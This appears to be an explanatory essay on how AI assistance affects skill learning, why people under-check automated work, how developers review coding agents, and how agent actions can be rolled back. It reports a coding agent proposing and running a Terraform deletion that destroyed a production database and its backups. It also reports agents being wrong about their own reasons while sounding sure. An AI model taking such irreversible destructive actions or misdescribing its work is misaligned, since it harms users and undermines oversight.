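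People's accuracy on the items they discussed with the chatbot rose by about 21 points on average. But being told that a picture is fake doesn't necessarily teach someone to spot the next one. A better test of learning is people's accuracy at the start of the third session, two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The fall could be due to chance, but people are unlikely to have improved by much.

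Rani and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy on new items immediately after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in the third session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. The researchers suggest that people who had learned to trust the AI's checking became less vigilant themselves.

The study can't establish this because it had no group that judged news items for a month without a chatbot. People without one might also have grown careless by the third session, or tired by the end of 40 minutes. Scores held up better at the start of each session than at the end, which suggests a cause that wears off between sessions. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause and call for a comparison group.

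The missing group also limits what the study can show about learning. Participants discussed only a dozen items in a month. Perhaps nobody learns to spot fakes from so few, with or without AI, in which case the chatbot didn't keep them from learning.

Some of them still believed they had learned. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as people who doubted the chatbot at first and came to trust it. One said in the first session that it hadn't taught them anything, and four weeks later credited it with teaching them to compare sources. That person may well have picked up a useful habit, but the group as a whole had become no better at telling real news from fake.

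### Tasks where people learned anyway

Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a computer game, steering a square to intercept moving targets worth different numbers of points. An assistant could mark the best place to click next. Some people had the assistant throughout, some never had it, some had it only in the first eight minutes and some only in the last eight.

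People who always had the assistant scored about 10% higher than those who never did. Those who lost it halfway scored lower without it, but no lower than people who had practised alone all along, so the researchers detected no transfer effect against unaided practice. It is less certain how much the early assisted play had taught them. They did better than complete beginners, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

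Karny and colleagues suspect that the kind of task made the difference. The game depends more on quick perception than on reasoning, and players still did most of the work themselves, following the targets and clicking in time. By contrast, someone who types "answer?" next to a fraction doesn't practice any of the steps needed to solve the next one.

Logic puzzles fall somewhere between the two. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* randomly assigned 124 people to solve puzzles with no help, with help that carried a small points penalty, or with help that carried a larger one. Each request revealed the correct place of one of six objects, so people still had to work out the rest. All three groups improved. In the final round, without help, they were equally accurate, but people who had faced the small penalty took about 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had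 never had help. The measure combining speed and accuracy gave only weak evidence of a difference.

The share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help slightly predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. By contrast, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy users of AI did worse than comparable peers, while light users did about as well as similar people who used none. In both studies, people chose how to use the help, so the same doubts apply as to the six patterns among programmers.

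The clearest benefit comes from a writing task. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, although they spent less time and typed less. In a second experiment, people who practised with the tool again did better than those who practised alone, but no better than people who only saw an AI-written letter they couldn't edit. People seem to have learned from the example. Readers can imitate a good letter, whereas an answer such as 17/20 doesn't show them how to add two fractions. This can't be the whole explanation, because a working Trio program is also an example, and the programmers who received one without asking about it did not learn much from it.

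The form of the help also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), an AI system gave people recommendations about exercise, and some of its explanations contrasted its choice with the one a person would probably have made. People who received these explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who received ordinary ones. The study compared two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that either is better than practising alone. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. Trattner notes that in school mathematics, too, a tutor designed to guide pupils avoided most of the harm that an unrestricted assistant caused.

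### After two days, and after thirty months

Most of these tests came within minutes, but *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) also tested students two days later. In the study, 55 computer science students did three short programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT students scored 89% on the tasks and the others 69%. Straight afterwards, the students answered ten questions about the tasks without being able to see their code. The ChatGPT students scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

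The gap did not close in 48 hours. But the students answered the same questions both times, and answering them once may have helped everyone remember. The questions also mixed general programming concepts with details of the students' own solutions, and a student could forget those details and still have learned to program. Bergh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI help improved Python beginners' code but did not significantly affect retention, either immediately or a week later.

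People's habits may also change over longer periods. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a 12-week chess course in which some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. They asked about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The system rationed help to other students, who improved steadily and eventually caught up. A programmer who starts by asking only about concepts may similarly start asking the assistant to write the code, as four of Shen and Tamkin's participants did within 35 minutes.

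The longest-running evidence is from schools, in a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, cited by Trattner, that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students began to use AI, their homework marks rose but their marks in closed-book exams fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. A teacher who relied on homework would have thought they were learning more. However, students were not randomly assigned to use AI. The estimates compare students who started using it at different times, and are only right if those students would otherwise have progressed alike. That assumption would fail if, for example, students turned to AI because the course had become too hard.

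## Able to check but not checking: complacency and the cost of a check

A skill helps only when a person uses it, and the officers of the Royal Majesty did not use their second receiver while the ship drifted off course. Researchers call failures of this kind complacency or automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes justify. Automation bias means giving the system's output too much weight, often instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead a person to do nothing because no alarm sounded (an omission error) or to follow bad advice (a commission error).

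*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. According to the review, both affect experts as well as novices, practice alone doesn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

A person may miss an error because they didn't check or because they weren't able to find it. One way to distinguish these causes is to tell the person there is a mistake and ask them to find it. Anyone who then finds it was able to check all along. Oertel and colleagues' participants knew that their programs contained errors and still missed a fifth of those in the assisted code, so not looking can't explain much of that shortfall. In ordinary work nobody gives this warning, so an error that slips through may have either cause.

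### Watching gauges while doing something else

In two classic experiments on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the main task, people steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges. For some people the program detected the same share of faults throughout, and for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady program were much worse at noticing the faults it missed than people with the varying one.

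*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail a 24-person experiment of this design. Participants kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. Beside these tasks, four meters showed temperatures and pressures. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the program detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told all participants that the program was not completely reliable.

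The steady program caught 14 of the 16 faults for some people and 9 of 16 for others. People with the alternating program soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate stayed low for people with a steady program. The gap was clear from the second ten-minute period onwards. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and the people who had worked with a steady program improved but did not catch up.

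Both groups were able to do the task, since they had caught most faults when they practised by hand. In the 1993 experiments, people who only had to watch the gauges also caught faults very efficiently, however reliable the program was. People missed faults because they were dividing their attention between the gauges and other work.

That leaves a charitable reading, because the researchers had told people to focus on steering and fuel. Perhaps they simply did as they were asked, in which case a low detection rate is not proof of complacency. But the people who caught more faults did not do detectably worse at steering or fuel, so the extra watching seems to have cost them little. People whose program missed seven faults in ten minutes also caught no larger a share of them than people whose program missed two. Anyone who was matching their attention to the error rate should have watched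 the worse program more closely. (With 24 people spread over four schedules, a moderate difference could have escaped notice.)

### What happens when automation does more of the work

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which range from −1 (every increase in automation made performance worse) to 1 (every increase improved it). More automation tended to improve routine performance while the automation worked (an average of 0.51), but to worsen performance after it broke down and people had to take over by hand (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of what the system was doing as automation increased (−0.29).

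The pattern was strongest in experiments that compared automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. In the six experiments that made this comparison, the correlation was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second correlation is less reliable than it looks. Still, it is consistent with the Zurich study, in which walkers remembered the route better when they had made some of the choices themselves. A coding agent goes further than both kinds of automation, because it chooses the change and also makes it.

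The overall finding for breakdowns comes from nine experiments. Five found that more automation made things worse, three found no effect, and one found the opposite. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. A breakdown is also an unusually obvious failure, so these experiments show more about how people cope once they know something is wrong than about whether they would have noticed a plausible mistake.

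### When a check pays

Someone who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may simply be making good use of their time. Nobody recalculates a supermarket receipt by hand every week. If the definition of complacency is to mean anything, there has to be some way to work out how much checking the error rate and the stakes do justify. A simple rule is that a check pays when

probability of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

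Suppose a programmer's agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of its tasks, the programmer would catch half of these mistakes by reading the code, and catching one early saves 600 minutes of repairs. (These numbers and those in the table are invented.) Checking a task then saves an average of 2% × 50% × 600 = 6 minutes of repairs, so it saves time overall only if the check takes less than 6 minutes.

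| Situation | Probability of an error | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Longest check that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | 600 min | 6 min |
| The programmer's skill fades | 2% | 20% | 600 min | 2.4 min |
| The agent improves | 0.5% | 50% | 600 min | 1.5 min |
| The agent improves and skill fades | 0.5% | 20% | 600 min | 0.6 min |
| The agent improves, but the work is critical | 0.5% | 50% | 12,000 min | 30 min |

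The objection is therefore partly right. When the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the programmer should check less, and it is wrong to call this complacency. But the last row shows that a low error rate alone doesn't justify skipping the check. If a mistake would corrupt a hospital's records, half an hour of checking can be worthwhile even though the agent is right 99.5% of the time.

The "loss avoided" is also smaller than the total damage from a mistake, because it excludes damage the programmer couldn't have prevented and damage somebody could easily repair later. A reliable undo button therefore reduces the value of checking first. The loss avoided also depends on who bears the damage. A contractor who hands over the code and never sees it again may lose almost none of the 600 minutes, so it may make sense for the contractor to check less than the client would want.

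The same rule determines how thorough a check should be. Suppose a one-minute skim catches 30% of the mistakes and a 20-minute reading catches 50%. At the starting point in the table, the skim is worth 3.6 minutes and takes one minute. The full reading would add only 2.4 minutes of value for another 19 minutes of work. Skimming is therefore the right choice, even though it misses 70% of the mistakes.

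In practice, people seldom know the numbers. The error rate is especially hard to know because people can learn it only by checking, and someone who has stopped checking won't find out that it has risen. For this reason alone, a few thorough checks on randomly chosen tasks can be worthwhile, even where the rule would reject each of them.

### How fading skill makes it reasonable not to check

The second row of the table matters most for a person's long-term ability to verify. For a programmer who used to catch half of the agent's mistakes and now catches a fifth, a check saves only 2.4 minutes on average, so it is no longer worth doing if it takes five. It probably also takes longer than before, since reading code is slower for someone out of practice. A programmer who stops checking at this point is making the right choice given their current ability, not being lazy.

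But reading the agent's code was also practice. Without that practice, programmers may become even less likely to catch an error, which makes the next check even less worthwhile. The evidence that such skills fade is strongest for pilots and mixed elsewhere, so this spiral is possible but not established for programmers. It could happen without anyone behaving foolishly, and telling people to be more careful would not stop it.

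The rule leaves this out because it counts only the error that a check might catch today. At the original error rate, the skill is worth one minute per task, since the skilled programmer spends five minutes checking to save six, while the unskilled one skips the check and gains nothing. Now suppose that an update goes wrong and the agent's error rate jumps to 20%. Even the unskilled programmer should then check, and a five-minute check saves the skilled programmer a net 55 minutes and the unskilled one 19, so the skill is worth 36 minutes per task. In this way the skill is like insurance, which people tend to drop after a few years without a claim.

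An employer could reasonably pay for that insurance, as airlines do when they send pilots to a simulator, but an individual programmer with a deadline has less reason to. In Gan and Gan's model of the employer's choice, an organisation buys less practice as its automated checker improves.

### Mistakes that pass the tests

People may miss problems in an agent's work because they don't look or because they can't recognize them. An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) can partly separate the two causes. The 36 participants were given six short Python tasks and a coding agent that wrote each function. In two tasks the code was right. In two it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that revealed the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a mistake; in a billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting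 them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which results were available. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did nothing beyond the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
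| Produced evidence of the mistake without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the mistake but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the mistake | 28 |

Only the first row clearly shows people not looking. The 14 tasks in the three rows before the last mostly involve people who tried to check but did not succeed. The largest group of failures, the 23 general checks, is ambiguous. Someone who reruns the supplied example may not care enough to invent a better one, or may not know which example would expose a fault. To catch the billing mistake, a person had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then realize that the balance should be zero.

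There are signs of both causes. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, which suggests that ability mattered, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But halfway through the session, people saw how their first three solutions had done, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They can't have become much better at Python in that time. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better.

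The participants were poor judges of their own checking. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the mistake remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In terms of the rule, they put the remaining probability of an error close to zero. People who fixed a mistake spent almost 11 minutes on the task, compared with about six for those who didn't. This is weak evidence that more time catches more mistakes, since the repair itself takes time.

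A visible failure may briefly make people more attentive. People fixed the hidden mistake in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after one whose code had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Calling all of this complacency would be harsh. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort, which is true in a laboratory, where an undetected billing error harms nobody.

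### What developers check when an agent writes the code

The evidence on how developers check code when the stakes are real comes mainly from their own reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. To review an agent's code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% read the diffs (displays of the changed lines), and 53% focused on understanding the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

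In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 55% found it hard to review changes that were large or spread over several files. A long change takes more time to read, and each line takes more effort because the reviewer has to work out how the edit in one file affects the others. Splitting the work into small tasks helps, and experienced developers do this on purpose.

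About as many (51%) had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible. When a person writes code in a hurry, clumsy names and leftover notes often show a reviewer where the thinking was weak. An agent's code tends to be equally tidy everywhere, so its appearance doesn't show a reviewer where to look. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found this complaint throughout the blog posts and forum threads it analysed, along with the complaint that there is nobody to ask why the code is the way it is. The paper presents these as hypotheses, since its material records what programmers argue and not what happens when they review.

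Revisions multiply the time spent checking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. When these developers asked the agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have made changes elsewhere too. If each review takes ten minutes, two rounds of fixes bring the total to half an hour. Checking only a diff between the old and new versions shortens the later reviews, but it can miss errors, because an unchanged line can still go wrong if the agent changed something that the line depends on.

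Developers therefore use shortcuts. Some of those interviewed checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the summary of changes. Under the rule, a shortcut can be sensible if it catches a fair share of the mistakes for a fraction of the effort, but nobody interviewed had measured what share theirs caught. Careful reading doesn't guarantee that mistakes are caught either. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". That review took a lot of effort and presumably had a low chance of catching anything subtle.

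The developers checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

### Approving what the agent does

While writing a program, an agent may delete a file, send data to an outside service or read a password, and reading the finished code may not reveal this. Yet only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

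Many agents ask permission before such actions, but 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without looking closely. The figure was nearly the same among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code (61%) as among the rest (67%). The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. By the rule, permission requests deserve the most attention when the action can't be undone, but they come in long streams, nearly all of them harmless, and people learn to approve them without looking closely.

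Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This doesn't show that warnings make people careless, because people who use agents heavily probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but other differences could explain it. The survey also relied on volunteers, who each decided what "close review" meant.

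Records of real projects are somewhat more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues examined proposed changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. So developers don't necessarily check less as agents spread. But for 40% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined them was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 22% for human-written changes. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if such developers count as independent reviewers, and less if they don't. The records also can't show whether a reviewer read the change or just clicked a button.

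### Whether the time saved survives the checking

An agent that saves an hour and needs 20 minutes of checking still saves 40 minutes. Many productivity measurements leave out checking time, or count lines of code, which an agent can inflate. The best-known trial that included checking time found no time savings.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on large projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The measured time included corrections made after another developer had reviewed the work. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. An earlier trial at a company,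 *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found that developers were about 21% faster with AI.

Checking explains only part of the slowdown. With AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, about 11 of the 119 minutes would go to reviewing and cleaning up. Without that work, the task would still take about 108 minutes. The developers also knew their projects so well that an assistant had less to add.

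This result is now out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have long surpassed. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, started a second one with newer tools in August 2025 and has published the results (METR, 2026).

| Trial and group | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
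| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with no change in speed, but the bigger problem is that some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they would not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that an agent could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without one. Another completed none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. The tasks on which AI saved the most time were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably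 greater than the estimates. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, filled in the missing developers and tasks using deliberately generous assumptions and arrived at a speedup of about 20%. Its author offers this figure to illustrate how much the selection could hide, not as a best guess.

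Asking developers how much AI speeds them up is no substitute for measuring it. METR (2025) considered the finding that people misjudge their speedup more robust than the finding that AI slowed them down. METR (2026) has since added surveys as a cheap complement, though it acknowledges their flaws. It asks separately about speed and the value of the work produced.

The time savings have very probably become real since early 2025, and for many tasks, such as those in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, they are large enough that users could check the work carefully and still save time. But we can't tell from the trials how much of the saving depends on checking less. Some developers in the second METR trial said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they had used AI, so some of the measured saving may come from leaving out tests rather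 than from a faster agent.

### When an explanation makes a check cheaper

An assistant could make checking worthwhile again by making it faster. If a check is worth 2.4 minutes to a programmer with faded skill, a five-minute search for the right line isn't worthwhile, but a one-minute look at a line the agent has pointed out is, provided that it catches as much. Explanations and sources can help in this way, but they can also only make the programmer feel that a check is unnecessary.

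An explanation helps a person check an answer when it points to something that would look different if the answer were wrong. In the billing program, the agent might explain that line 40 subtracts refunds and that a $30 charge followed by a $30 refund leaves a balance of zero. The programmer can check this in seconds by reading line 40 or entering the two amounts. If the agent instead says that it has handled refunds and all edge cases carefully, the programmer has nothing specific to check, because the agent could say the same about code that was wrong.

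Sources work the same way. A link to a 60-page report leaves the user to find the relevant passage, while a page number and a quoted sentence can reduce the check to a minute. If users never open the source, the citation only gives them a reason to feel confident.

Developers sometimes check an explanation against the wrong thing. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues compared the agent's changes with its own account of them and concluded that the agent had done the right thing "based on what it said". This check would reveal that the agent had strayed from its stated plan, but not that the plan was based on a misunderstanding of the task. Another developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, and always sounded sure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some participants just asked the agent to check its work or handle edge cases.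 They got a reassuring reply without having to decide what might be wrong.

A diff is a simple kind of explanation, but it lets developers check a change directly because it shows the changed lines rather than a description of them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who read diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without checking, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This may be because careful people are more inclined to read diffs, or because developers are more likely to check when they have something specific to look at.

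## Going back: saved states and knowing where to return

A developer who spots a bad change in a diff still has to get back to a version that worked. The walkers in Zurich had to remember the way, but a computer can keep a copy of the earlier state, so going back may take only one click. Whether the click helps depends on four conditions:

1. An earlier state still exists.
2. The effects have not left the system that can be restored. Restoring your own mailbox doesn't remove an email from someone else's.
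3. Someone notices the error.
4. Someone knows which earlier point was good.

An undo function can meet the first condition, and the second for any change it covers, but not the other two. A programmer with a thousand saved versions won't open any of them unless they suspect a problem, and one who learns that the invoices are wrong still has to find out when the errors began.

### Three ways to go back

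A snapshot is a full copy of the files or the database at one moment. The system takes one before the agent starts and restores it if the result is bad. This is simple and fast, but it also erases any good work done since the snapshot.

A version history, such as the one programmers keep with Git, stores a series of saved versions and records what changed in each. A programmer can return to an old version, or reverse a single change and keep the later ones. To reverse a change, Git works out the opposite edit and applies it to the current files. If someone has since edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict and a person has to decide what the lines should be.

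A compensating action offsets an earlier action without erasing it, as a refund does for a double charge. Someone has to work out what the original action caused, choose an action that offsets as much of it as possible, and then deal with whatever remains. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem applied this idea to databases with the "saga", a long job divided into steps, each with its own compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

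### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent's context from the state of the outside world, and going back fully means restoring both. The context is the conversation and results the agent works from. It is only text, so the system can always cut it back to an earlier point. Files, databases and other people's inboxes are harder to restore. A user who rewinds the conversation may therefore see no trace of a deletion, although the file is still gone.

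Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes.

| Class | Can the agent undo it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, because the action changes nothing | Reading a file, searching a database |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete again |
| Compensable | Only roughly, and at a cost | Sending an email, booking a ticket with a cancellation fee |
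| Irreversible | No | Completing a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

(In computing, "idempotent" usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. The paper uses it more narrowly.)

A more capable model can't make an irreversible action, such as sending an email, reversible by planning better. Tool designers can make some actions reversible, for instance by adding a way to cancel a booking.

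Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for where to return when users change their minds partway through a task. The agent should go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Suppose it has booked a train, a hotel and a restaurant, and the user now wants a different hotel. Going back to just before the hotel booking keeps the train booking, which a full restart would discard. In tests with simulated tools, the rule gave results about as good as a full restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. But the user in these tests announces what has to change, and the rule assumes that the agent can tell which actions conflict with that change. These assumptions satisfy the third condition and most of the fourth.

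*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that saves an agent's context and files together each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a short note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also continued each of 50 failed runs both with and without rewinding, and 30% recovered with it, compared with 8% without.

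They then removed one part of the system at a time.

| What the agent got back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and a note on the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files and the note, but not the earlier context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and the note, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Nothing (it carried on from where it was) | 62.2% |

Rewinding the context but not the files was worse than rewinding neither. A likely reason is that the agent works as if the files were in their earlier state, even though they still contain changes from the failed attempt. A user who rewinds only the chat can create the same mismatch.

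The agents also had unusual help in these tasks, because a checking program described the first unmet requirement each time they submitted work. AgentRewind depends on such outside checks to recognise a stalled run, and it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model review the run at intervals, in case the agent has overlooked an error, and look for the latest saved point where the cause of the failure was absent. This improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. But the reviewer may share the agent's misconceptions, because it is also a language model.

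Few researchers have worked on this problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Even the 27 mix three different things, namely correcting the agent's own memory, unwinding a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last is the rarest. (The count describes research on memory and state, not products, and most coding agents now have some kind of undo.)

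Ding and colleagues also point out that rollback can cause new damage. If a system returns an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent has no memory of paying and may pay again. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of irreversible actions that survives the rollback.

### What recovery depends on

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five levels of reversibility and applies them to 536 agent tools from 20 providers.

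| Level | What it takes to recover | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing outside | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1 | Putting back the exact earlier state | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | 115 (21.5%) |

Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are at R4. This figure is rough because the labels are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the drafts, and 67 were higher. The table also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

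R1 requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the user or agent has permission to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested such claims in small experiments and found that the main difficulty was work other people had done after the change.

In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved version erased the person's work every time. A merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the person's. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

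Going back by one version, a common way to undo the latest save in Git, can undo the wrong person's change. If a colleague has saved a version since the agent did, the command removes the colleague's version from the top of the history and leaves the agent's in place. When this happened, the colleague's file stayed on disk.

In the database experiment, an agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the row. This would have passed as a perfect recovery in a test that only compared the database with its starting state. When the agent changed an existing row, the database saved the change at once, so the rollback command could not undo it. The researchers could still reverse the change if they had kept the old value and nobody had edited that row since.

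The browser experiment closed a tab that held an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost a draft in an unsaved rich-text editor. The reversibility of "Close tab" therefore depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results show how recovery can fail but not how often it does.

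### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

Most coding agents save checkpoints automatically, usually one for each request. Their documentation describes what the checkpoints restore. Examples include Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Anthropic's pages on Claude Code, and GitHub's pages on Copilot CLI.

| Agent | What going back can restore | What it leaves out |
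|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Project files that the agent affected, and the chat | Effects of terminal commands, network requests, deployments and outside services |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Files it changed with its own editing tools, the conversation, or both | Files changed by terminal commands, most edits by helper agents, most edits made outside the session |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | Files that Copilot changed, and the conversation | Files that someone has edited since, files over 10 MB, any turn that changed more than 500 files |
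| Replit | Project files, settings and the conversation, plus the development database if the user selects it | The production database, which needs a separate restore |

Claude Code lets the user rewind edits made with its editing tool, but not edits made with terminal commands. This gap is easy to overlook because the file looks the same either way. Tabnine's agent has the same gap, and it also makes no checkpoints when the user lets it run without pausing for approval, which is when the user is least likely to be watching.

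Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control for permanent history.

Designers also have to choose between rolling back everything and protecting later work. GitHub described an earlier design of Copilot CLI in which rewinding reset the entire workspace, including edits made by hand. The newer version skips any file that has changed since Copilot last wrote it, though the page still shows the old warning next to the new description. Skipping those files protects people's edits, but it can leave a project with a mix of files from before and after the agent's change, which may not work together. Similarly, Replit's default leaves the database alone, which protects recent data, but the restored code may depend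 on the database's old structure.

### How a course platform lost its database and got it back

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes one of the best-documented cases. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment based on a "state file" listing what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated everything as missing and began to build duplicates.

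Grigorev noticed the long list of new equipment, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the real equipment behind his course platform. The agent then proposed to delete everything through Terraform because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap and the reasoning seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. The command destroyed the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

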